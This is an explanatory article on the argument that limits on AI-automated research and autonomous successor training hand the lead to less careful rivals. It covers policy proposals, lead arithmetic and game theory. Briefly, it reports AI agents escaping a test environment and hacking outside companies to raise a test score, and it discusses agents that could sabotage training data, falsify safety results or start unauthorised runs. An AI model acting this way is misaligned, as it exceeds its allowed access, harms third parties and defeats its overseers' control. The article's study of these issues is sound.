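# The competitiveness objection to restricting automated AI research

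## Limits on letting AI train its successors, and the objection to them

Automated AI research is AI research and development in which AI systems do most of the work of designing, running and judging experiments. The competitiveness objection to restricting it is that a company or country that slows this work down, or requires human permission for it, will lose its lead to less careful rivals. The objection became more important in 2026, when AI companies were handing more of their research to their models, and legislators and some of the companies' own leaders joined the scientists who wanted limits.

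### How developers build a model, and how much of the work AI does

A frontier developer is a company or institute that trains models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Its researchers first test changes to the design, data or training method on small models to see which are likely to improve a full-size one. Engineers write the training code and prepare a very large cluster of specialised chips. The model then learns to predict text in a long and expensive first run called pretraining. In later training, it practises tasks such as programming and learns how its developer wants it to behave. Staff then test how capable and how dangerous the model is. The developer also uses the finished model internally, including to help build the next one.

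*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026 and written by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, divides AI development into engineering and research and gives figures for both. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. To test research ability, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 percent, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

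Choosing what to work on is the part of research that AI systems do least well. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour, and asked its models what they would have done next. In April 2026 the best model's suggestion beat the human's 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model of the previous November. But Anthropic had picked moments when the human chose badly, which favored the models. Where the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. These figures are more than half a year old, and Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing role in building its successors.

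Successor training is the training of a new, more capable model. It is autonomous when AI systems decide on it and run it without a human's approval. An AI system that ran the whole research cycle would choose the research questions, run and judge the experiments, settle the design of its successor, start the training run, and set the new model to work on its own successor. A developer could automate nearly all of its research and still have a person approve every training run, so a rule against autonomous successor training need not prohibit automated research.

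Recursive self-improvement is a process in which each AI model helps to build a better one, which then does the same faster. People disagree about what the term covers. In June, Anthropic used it only for a system that designs and develops its own successor, and added that "we are not there yet". In September, Amodei used it for something already starting across the industry. A law against recursive self-improvement would forbid a future practice under Anthropic's usage, but much of the companies' present work under Amodei's.

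Leading developers expect to fully automate AI research soon. Lermen (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicts a fully automated research system by 2028, and that in May 2026 Clark put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60 percent. Opinion outside the companies has been more divided. The report from a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes some people who fear that humans will lose the ability to understand and control AI, and others who see only a mundane extension of existing software tools.

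### The limits on offer

In a policy blueprint from August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, distinguishes two worries behind the proposals: automating AI research could bring forward dangers that would otherwise arrive later, such as AI help with biological attacks, and it could weaken human oversight. The second worry gained some substance in July 2026, when, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

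The strictest remedy is a ban on autonomous successor training. In September 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, announced plans for a Human Control Over AI Act, which would add criminal penalties and forbid self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) describes the ban as temporary. How much it would stop depends on how its drafters define self-improvement. The day before Khanna's announcement, the policy director of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called on AI companies to limit their use of recursive self-improvement immediately (Brakel, 2026, *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*).

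A milder rule requires human approval from a named person or body, who must review a step, such as a major training run, before it starts. AI systems may do the rest. International scientists called for this rule in 2024 as a red line for AI systems.

Under a waiting period, a developer may not use a new model to make later models more capable for a fixed time after training it. This gives people a chance to study the new model before it shapes the next one. Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic announced a 14-day wait in November 2026 and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

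Another limit would cap the pace of AI progress as a whole. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. That work includes alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. In July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". In the passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that deliberate pacing would need, but left open whether anyone should use them. The signatories of a September 2026 letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) go further. They want all frontier laboratories to immediately negotiate a common pacing framework that outside parties can check.

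IFP finds the word "pacing" vague and tries to define it more precisely. Under its proposal, analysts would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. When a developer crossed a threshold, the government would give that developer incentives to move staff and computing power from that research to safety work or to wider use of existing capabilities. AI could still improve much faster under this scheme than it does today. The proposals are also easy to combine. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that includes both a speed limit against full recursive self-improvement and a separate principle on pacing, along with risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators who work inside the companies.

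### What would count as approval

The requirement for human approval is unclear, although it sounds like the simplest of these rules. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) observed that the 2024 red line came without criteria for meaningful approval. The red line left open how large a run needs permission, what evidence the approver must see, and whether an AI system may write the summary on which the approver decides. Clymer, Duan and colleagues, who work at Chinese universities and laboratories as well as at Western safety organisations, drew on a two-day workshop with 20 participants. They proposed four safeguards as a bare minimum but did not try to define approval.

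Two of the safeguards should be in place by the time AI agents automate most of a developer's research and engineering. By the paper's test, that point has come when giving up the agents would reduce the developer's productivity more than dismissing half of its engineers and researchers. First, staff should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how the company trains and tests its systems and why it believes they are safe. They need this understanding because agents with aims of their own could sabotage the work by slipping dangerous material into training data or falsifying the results of safety experiments. Second, the developer should have tools that catch agents misusing compute (the computing power, mostly specialised chips, needed to train and run AI models), for instance by starting an unauthorised training run.

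The remaining safeguards concern a threshold that AI may never cross. Past it, agents could improve to catastrophic capabilities within about a year, using less than 100 times the compute that frontier developers spend on training and help from at most a handful of people with generic technical skills. Catastrophic capabilities are those sufficient to kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. Before AI reaches that threshold, Clymer and colleagues want developers to rapidly disclose potentially catastrophic risks to their home governments, including risks from models used only internally. They also want security strong enough to stop both people and the AI systems themselves from stealing critical software.

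None of these measures caps speed, and Clymer and colleagues describe their thresholds as nonbinding communication tools. Still, the demand for understanding comes close to a standard for approval. They add that developers should not rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. An executive who permits a run based on an AI-written report that nobody can check has approved it in name only. This matters for competition because signing off takes a minute, while a real examination takes time from the people a developer can least spare. Anyone who claims that approval would be a small burden, or a ruinous one, should say which kind of approval they mean.

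### The objection, premise by premise

Anthropic stated the worry itself in June: a slowdown that simply lets the least cautious actors catch up could leave everyone less safe. Written out as an argument, the objection goes like this:

1. The limit slows down whoever accepts it.
2. At this stage of AI development, speed decides who leads.
3. Rivals will not accept the limit.
4. Those rivals are less careful, or would use the lead worse.
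5. So the limit makes the outcome worse than no limit would.

Premise 1 is nearly trivial if it means only that some delay occurs. The argument needs more: a delay long enough, set against the developer's lead, for somebody else to get past. (A lead is the number of months of progress, at a stated pace, that separate one developer or country from the next.)

Premise 2 is that AI research differs from industries where losing a few weeks seldom matters. The support for it comes from work on what happens after AI research is automated. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, soon after AI systems become able to do AI research, a developer could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones now. Progress would then be much faster than today, and better models might speed it up again. A developer who got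 there a month early would therefore gain far more than a month's progress at the present rate. If faster progress does not lead to further acceleration, a developer who is a month late stays only a month behind.

Premise 3 rests on the temptation to continue while others pause. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, as Anthropic points out, and whoever continues "could inherit the lead". The objection also needs premise 4, because a change of leader is a loss only if the new leader is less careful or less well-meaning than the old one.

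Even someone who grants all four premises is not yet committed to the conclusion, because the limit presumably buys some safety for as long as the careful developer stays ahead. A little algebra shows what is missing. Suppose, to keep things simple, that without the limit the careful developer is sure to lead. Let *u* be the chance of disaster in that case, *s* the chance if it leads under the limit, and *r* the chance if the rival leads, with *r* greater than *s*. Let *q* be the probability that the limit hands the rival the lead. The limit makes things worse only if

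*q* × (*r* − *s*) > *u* − *s*.

The objection succeeds only if the chance that the limit leads to losing the lead, multiplied by the extra danger from the rival, exceeds the safety gained from the limit. With invented figures of 10 percent for *u*, 6 percent for *s* and 20 percent for *r*, that chance must be more than about 29 percent. If the rival is worse and *r* is 40 percent, a 12 percent chance is enough. People who agree on every premise can therefore disagree about the conclusion because they estimate these quantities differently.

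### Rival companies, rival states and slow reviewers

Two arguments are called the competitiveness objection. In the first, the rivals are other companies. Axios compares the laboratories' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, thinks a slowdown has no chance for this reason. Stokel-Walker (2026) quotes him in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*: "I'm not even talking China—Elon Musk would never slow down." People mostly fear that commercial pressure will make companies careless, and a national law is an obvious remedy because it binds every company in the country at once. Amodei's September plan includes a similar step, in which companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards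 and on limits to the rate of progress. He concedes that some forms of coordination will need government support to be legal.

In the other argument the rival is a state, which in the American debate means China, and the fear is also about what the winner would do with its lead. Amodei calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. A national law would not solve this problem and may make it worse. IFP warns that limits the United States enforces only at home may put its companies at a disadvantage against Chinese ones. Solving it would require an agreement between governments and a way for each to verify that the other is complying. Both arguments apply to a single company that waits voluntarily. Khanna's ban would address the argument about companies, at least among American ones, but not the argument about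 states.

Another complaint often made alongside these arguments is that human review is too slow for research run by machines. This complaint does not depend on competition, since it would apply equally if the world had only one AI developer. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at the company, and explains this by Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If people still do a share *h* of the original work at their old pace, and machines do the rest *k* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*). If people do a tenth of the work and machines do the rest 50 times faster, the process runs about 8.5 times faster, and no improvement in the machines can make it more than 10 times faster.

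The complaint supports premise 1, that the limit slows research, but not the other premises. It also applies more strongly to some limits than others. Checking every code change requires a person to review each small step, while approving major training runs requires far fewer decisions.

### Where the replies break the argument

Advocates of joint limits deny premise 3, that rivals will not accept the limit. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the employees who signed the July statement reason that no single company or country can slow things down alone. They accept the objection to unilateral restraint and use it to argue for joint restraint. Anthropic says it expects it would slow down if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. IFP's condition for any near-term policy is that it should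 not systematically disadvantage the more cautious companies and countries, which makes the objection a design requirement.

People who think approval causes little delay reject premise 1 in the form the argument requires, which is that the delay would be long enough to lose the lead. They can make this reply even if they believe the worst about the rivals and expect them to sign no agreement.

Someone who thinks slower progress is worth losing some of the lead can accept premises 1 to 4 and still reject the conclusion, on the grounds that the limit would reduce risk more than a rival's lead would increase it. Defenders of this view may add that a developer's good intentions make little difference once it has lost control of its systems, so an unrestricted race is almost as dangerous with the careful developer in front as with the rival. In the invented figures above, that would raise *u*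 from 10 percent to, say, 18. If the limit still brought the risk down to 6 percent, and the rival's figure stayed at 20, the limit would do harm only if its chance of giving the lead away were above about 86 percent.

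## The case that limits hand the lead to less careful rivals

The objection's most powerful advocate is Donald Trump. On 26 September 2026, just after a three-day summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" for AI. He said people who wanted brakes were trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". According to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), Trump turned down joint work with China for the same reason: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

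Trump also compared fears about AI to the "hoaxes" of climate change and the Russia investigation. This is a separate and much simpler argument against limits. If the danger is imaginary, a limit adds no safety, and any chance of losing the lead is reason enough to reject it. Only people who take the danger seriously need the full competitiveness objection, and some of them have made the best case for it.

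### The objection in Washington

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that a moratorium on AI development would cost the country its edge over China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, wanted the companies to be accountable for what they build but thought it important to stay ahead of China. Qi (2026) reports both remarks, crediting Reuters, in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Jodey Arrington, a Republican congressman from Texas, said the country should err on the side of innovation because it must beat China. Foxhall and Dey (2026), in *U.S. should err on the side of AI innovation, U.S. Rep. says*, report that a former chief executive of the job site Indeed called this a false argument.

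Senator Ted Cruz went furthest, saying he would rather have American killer robots than Chinese ones, according to El Destape's *Un senador de Texas habló sobre los peligros de la IA* (2026). *Si van a ser robots asesinos, que sean estadounidenses* (2026), from the Russian state outlet RT en Español, reports his reason, which is that nobody can stop the development of AI, because China is going at full speed. Cruz concedes nearly everything about the danger and argues only that the rival is worse. His argument makes sense if the robots obey the country that built them, but whose they are matters much less if they obey nobody.

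David Sacks, an investor who was the White House's AI czar until March 2026 and now chairs the president's council of science advisers, takes a different position. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks told the two companies to go ahead and slow down, since they are the frontier. But he rejected their requests for the state to suspend antitrust law, which he described as "so you can form a cartel", and to set up an approval process that would override product liability. He argues that a company whose model enables a serious cyberattack already faces huge claims for damages, so the market rewards caution without help from regulators.

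The Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) endorses Sacks's argument and adds the China argument, warning that global pacing would mean "ceding the American edge". It cites a comparison with Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who wanted international control of atomic energy after 1945 and whom President Truman called a "crybaby scientist".

The two arguments are hard to reconcile. Anthropic and OpenAI make up much of the American frontier, so if they slowed down voluntarily, the country's lead over China would shrink just as it would under a law. Someone who accepts a voluntary slowdown can still object to cartels and regulators, but can hardly also argue that America has no time to lose. Sacks could reply that companies spending their own money will slow down only as much as is profitable. That is an argument for markets over regulators, and it doesn't depend on competition with China.

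### The objection from inside a frontier developer

Amodei believes the dangers are real, which makes his version of the objection harder to dismiss. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the recipe is so simple that powerful AI almost emerges by itself from the right data and enough computing power. If every company in the democratic countries slowed down, by agreement or under a law, he expects that "authoritarian countries would simply keep going", because the technology has enormous economic and military value and nobody has a way to enforce a deal on them.

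On this argument, even all the democracies together are too small a group to slow down alone, which is a much stronger claim than that one company cannot. The stakes follow from Amodei's definition of powerful AI as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and that its developer can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. In January he thought it might be only one or two years away.

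Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, describes two possible futures. In the first, the United States tightens its export controls on advanced chips, obstructs distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger model) and speeds up the use of AI at home. Democracies then hold a lead of 12 to 24 months and write the rules for the technology. In the second, the United States leaves the loopholes open. Chinese companies catch up or move ahead, and authoritarian governments shape the norms and use the best models for automated repression.

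Safety rules don't decide the outcome in either future. In the second, America loses its lead because it is lax about chips and the outputs of its models. The scenarios therefore support the objection's view of what is at stake, but they give no reason to think that human approval or a waiting period would cause enough delay to matter.

Anthropic wants a wide lead over Chinese laboratories partly for the sake of safety. It argues that if those laboratories caught up, companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. That is a serious reason to keep the lead. It is also a reason to use the lead to be more cautious, because otherwise it makes nobody safer.

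As evidence that the rivals are less careful, Anthropic reports that only 3 of the 13 top Chinese laboratories published any safety evaluation results in 2025. It also cites a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, and one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These differences are real, but they concern disclosure and misuse, so they are little evidence of how carefully a Chinese developer would supervise AI systems doing its research.

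By November Amodei was proposing a legal speed limit. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), summarises Amodei's answer to the worry about China, which is that there are other ways to slow China down and that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. In January any substantial slowdown had looked like surrender, but by November the lead looked more like something America could partly give up, and the argument became about how large the lead is and how quickly a given limit would use it up.

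### How fast a lead runs out

Let the leader be *L* months ahead, where a month means a month of progress at today's pace. The leader moves at speed *a* and the rival at speed *b*, with today's pace as 1. Every month the rival gains *b* − *a* months of progress, so it draws level after

*L* / (*b* − *a*) months.

Suppose that automated AI research lets an unrestricted developer move three times as fast as today (*b* = 3), and that the leader is six months ahead at today's pace. If a ban on automated research keeps the leader at that pace (*a* = 1), the catch-up time for an unrestricted rival is 3 months. If the leader automates too, but a rule requiring human approval slows it by a tenth (*a* = 2.7), the catch-up time is 20 months. The competitive penalty of a restriction is the share of research speed that a developer loses by obeying it.

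| Leader's speed | Competitive penalty | Catch-up time, 2-month lead | Catch-up time, 6-month lead | Catch-up time, 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 33% | 2 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 2.4 | 20% | 3.3 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| 2.7 | 10% | 6.7 months | 20 months | 40 months |

All of these numbers are illustrative, and the formula assumes constant speeds and a rival who can automate its research as fully as the leader can. Even so, a six-month lead would disappear within a season under one kind of slowdown and last well over a year and a half under another. This difference helps explain why people who discuss "slowing down" in general so often misunderstand each other. The objection is strong against a ban that only one side observes, and much weaker against a light approval rule.

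A complete halt is the worst case. If the leader stops while a rival works at triple today's pace, the rival gains three months of progress every month, so a six-week halt would erase four and a half months of a six-month lead. At today's pace, the same halt would erase only a month and a half. This is the best argument that the leader loses more through restraint as research speeds up.

The same argument can be made in terms of compounding. Suppose that capability, on some suitable measure, doubles every three months. A six-week delay is half a doubling, so the delayed developer falls behind by a factor of the square root of 2, or about 1.4. If capability doubles every month, six weeks is one and a half doublings and the factor is about 2.8. These figures are also illustrative, but in general a fixed delay leaves a developer further behind when the field moves faster.

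A permanent loss of speed is different because the gap it creates keeps growing. A developer that runs 10 percent slower than its rival for a year falls behind by a factor of about 1.3 if the rival doubles every three months, and about 2.3 if the rival doubles every month.

However, if both developers keep doubling at the same rate after a single delay, the ratio between them stays at 1.4 or 2.8. The ratio grows only if being ahead also makes a developer double faster, which is a separate claim about AI research that compounding alone does not establish.

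### Anthropic's six weeks

In late November Anthropic put some of its own lead at risk by delaying its next model by at least six weeks to improve the company's security and the model's alignment (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

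By those figures, the delay is a much larger share of Anthropic's lead over its American competitors than of the US lead over China. Anthropic postponed only a pretraining run and could continue its other research, so the loss should be smaller than the formula gives for a developer that halts completely.

Whether an objector would oppose the delay depends on the objection. The delay is acceptable by Sacks's standard, since Anthropic acted alone and asked for no waiver. A six-week wait for better security is also closer to what the policy writer Leicht (2026) favours than to what he rejects. Twelve days earlier, in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, he had criticised a general pause, warning that halting AI progress and resuming later from a worse position looks like a "blunder". He thinks pacing is different because it lets people choose the speed and go faster again when they are comfortable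 with security.

Critics on the other side thought America's lead over China too short to provide the safety that Amodei hopes to gain from it. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the lead is nowhere near that long. Lifland would pause as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would accept the objection and have America go on "as slowly as possible without losing to China".

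### Why this lead might matter more than earlier ones

People who raise this objection point first to war. Anthropic expects a state that controls a newly capable model to deploy it militarily within weeks, whereas earlier weapons took years. Its example is Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April 2026, which can find software flaws and combine them into attacks on its own. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to break into critical American infrastructure.

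The example shows that a head start of a few months can be dangerous while it lasts. But defenders who get the same tools can close the security holes, as Firefox's developers did, so such an advantage may well fade.

A broader argument concerns repression. Authoritarian rulers have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, which has limited their power. Capable AI systems may remove that need. Anthropic adds that the countries where the most advanced AI is built will shape the rules for its use everywhere. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made this fear central to an essay against AI safety regulation, writing that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance" and the West does not. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by a journalist at the AI policy publication Transformer, quotes the line and traces the argument's history.

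The largest claim is that those who fall behind may never catch up. According to Transformer, some officials in the Biden administration came to believe that AI as capable as people was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance, or a "decisive strategic advantage". Anthropic argues that a lead can sustain itself because more compute lets a laboratory run more experiments, which yield better algorithms, and the resulting models help build their successors.

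If the mechanism works, though, it favours whoever has more compute, and Anthropic says that is the United States by a wide margin. With that advantage, a country might still pull away from its rival after a modest delay, only somewhat later. Anthropic also expects a continuing contest and dislikes the word "race", because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. In a continuing contest, losing a month is a real setback, but the side that loses it can hope to make it up.

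### What a careful developer loses by falling behind

Another argument is that a leading company can influence other developers. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and market pressure leads others to copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices led them to choose it, and says that after a few such messages those companies almost always take an interest. A leading company can "pull others upward with more force", so if Anthropic fell behind by being careful, the whole field might become less careful.

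There is some evidence for this influence. Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and a White House accord later recommended similar steps for the industry, although that does not prove that Anthropic's example led to the recommendation. Much of the other evidence is Amodei's own account of how recruits and competitors behaved.

Amodei also makes two concessions that weaken the argument. He says the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is not in front, so Anthropic would lose only some of its influence by slipping to second place. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz argues that if Anthropic can set an example from second place, it has less reason to race for first. He adds that if Anthropic's own standard is still "woefully inadequate", as he thinks it is, then drawing others into both races is not worth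 it.

Anthropic applies similar reasoning to governments. It supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety but thinks these talks are most likely to succeed while America holds a large lead. A country that had fallen behind would have less to offer and less to threaten with.

### A rival both close and unrestrained

By this formula, the objection depends on a rival that is close behind and faster than the leader. Even a fast rival takes a long time to catch up if *L* is large, and it never catches up if *b* is no greater than *a*. Suppose the leader would move at triple speed without a limit, and the rival, short of chips, can manage only double. The leader can then give up as much as a third of its speed without its lead shrinking.

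Trump's claim that America leads China "by a lot" weakens his case against restrictions. If America is that far ahead, it can be more cautious than a country that is barely ahead. A large lead may be worth keeping, but its size gives little reason to think that a small delay would lose it. The objection is most convincing when the lead is narrow, so a president who thinks it is wide needs some further reason to refuse every restriction.

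People who think the lead is narrow have the better premise, but they still have to show that the rival is free to move fast. Anthropic describes Chinese laboratories as close behind, but also says that a shortage of compute holds them back and that the compute gap appears to be widening. It reconciles these claims by saying that smuggled or remotely rented chips and distillation have kept those laboratories near the frontier. If so, closing the loopholes protects the lead more directly than refusing safety rules at home does, and a government could do both.

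The conditions are easier to meet for a company worried about its American competitors. Those competitors are often only a few months behind, they can buy the same chips, and without a law nothing restrains them. The objection is therefore stronger against one company slowing down alone than against a whole country doing so, although politicians raise it almost entirely about the country.

### Who gains from the argument

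Many of the people who warn of losing to China would profit from what they recommend. Transformer traces this pattern to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work in areas like facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 a California bill, SB 1047, would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman later launched a political fund, Leading the Future, which raised more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry and to oppose policies that would help China win.

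The argument has also helped to sell products. Palantir and Scale AI, which supply the American military, pressed for a larger Pentagon budget for AI to counter China, and won contracts worth up to $10 billion and $249 million respectively. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and soon launched a hedge fund that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, much of it in energy, chips and data centres. In 2017 Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had begun a huge state project to build human-level AI and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

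A neutral reader should worry most that people use the same premise to support so many policies. Anthropic cites competition with China to ask for tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. When OpenAI advised the Trump administration on its AI plan, it mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. If the need to beat China can be used to justify all of these policies, it is little evidence for any of them by itself.

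Transformer accepts that some of these people are sincere, and discloses that its own main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic. Those who want to slow down also have money at stake. Sacks says the companies' motives are not purely altruistic, because a disaster would expose them to ruinous claims. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), a July report by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, says he also accuses Anthropic of attacking freely available Chinese models because it "doesn't want to have the competition". But Transformer lists Sacks as an investor in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*, notes that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, disagreed with pacing in the same week that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed it. Huang has a financial interest too,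 because Nvidia sells more chips if nobody slows down.

In *...Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Karpf (2026) makes the charge from the opposite direction. Karpf argues that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests cannot be aligned, and that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's sale of shares. The sale raised $81 billion, and the shares began trading eleven days before Amodei announced the six-week delay. Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the stock market pulls companies away from restraint even when they sincerely want it. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin notes that AI stocks fell after the companies' leaders called for a slowdown. By that reasoning, a call to slow down hurts the caller financially, which makes it somewhat more credible than a call to carry on.

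None of this refutes the objection. A person with shares in a chip company can be right about China, and the catch-up formula gives the same result whoever uses it. But self-interest matters when an argument depends on facts that outsiders cannot check. The formula's inputs are facts of this kind, because only a developer knows how long its reviews take, how much speed it would lose by waiting, and how far ahead its unreleased models are. A company that wants no limit has a reason to overstate the penalty and understate the lead.

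## The case for limits that rivals adopt together

The competitiveness objection is strongest against a developer that slows down alone. If every serious rival slows to the same speed, a six-month lead stays at six months. Amodei relies on this when he writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". The objector answers with premise 3, that rivals will refuse the limit or cheat on it. Whether they would do so depends on what each side wants to do when the other holds back, and on how much of the other's conduct each can check.

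### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Suppose two developers, A and B, can each race or hold back. In this example, the invented payoffs are 10 for winning, 2 for losing, and 7 each if both hold back. A developer that races alone wins. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so its average payoff is 6. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 7, 7 | 2, 10 |
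| **A races** | 10, 2 | 6, 6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing whether or not B races, because A gets 10 instead of 7 if B holds back and 6 instead of 2 if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 6, when they could have had 7 by holding back. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each side would break it even if it were certain that the other would keep it.

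Now suppose that any race, whether one side races or both do, carries a 40 percent chance that people lose control of AI, which would leave both sides with a payoff of 0. Every expected payoff from a race then falls by 40 percent.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 7, 7 | 1.2, 6 |
| **A races** | 6, 1.2 | 3.6, 3.6 |

A still prefers to race if B races, but now prefers to hold back if B does, because holding back gives A a payoff of 7 and racing gives it 6. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable in this game.

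With these values, the game changes once the risk passes 30 percent. If a disaster counted as −20 rather than 0, because extinction is far worse than losing a contest, a risk above 10 percent would be enough to change it. If a second racer greatly increased the danger, A might do best to hold back even while B raced, which is the argument for accepting the loss of some of one's lead.

In a stag hunt, the obstacle is doubt about the other side. In the second table, A should hold back only if it is at least 71 percent sure that B will. If the risk rises to 60 percent, A needs to be only 35 percent sure, so developers who are more afraid of losing control need less trust in each other. Both must be afraid, though, because if B thinks the danger is a hoax, as Trump has called it, B is playing the first game and will race, and A's best response is to race too.

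Verification helps in both games. In the stag hunt, it gives each side confidence that the other will comply. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating even if it trusts the other, but inspections can remove that gain. If A catches B early enough to rejoin the race on equal terms, B gets 6 from cheating instead of 10, so B does better by complying once the chance of detection exceeds 75 percent.

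### What racing does to safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman worked out a fuller model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that this AI causes no disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e*, called enmity, measures how much the teams hate losing to each other.

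When two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by a gap *g*, the other team can overtake a leader with safety level *s* only by setting its own safety level below *s* − *g*. Winning is then worth at most *s* − *g* to that team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is its enmity toward the leader. It therefore stays behind as long as *s* is no greater than *g*/*e*, and the leader chooses that level, or full safety if the gap is larger than *e*. With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Halving the enmity raises the safety level to 0.6.

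A bigger lead does make a careful leader safer, which partly supports the objection. But reducing enmity between rivals has the same effect, and a government can work on both.

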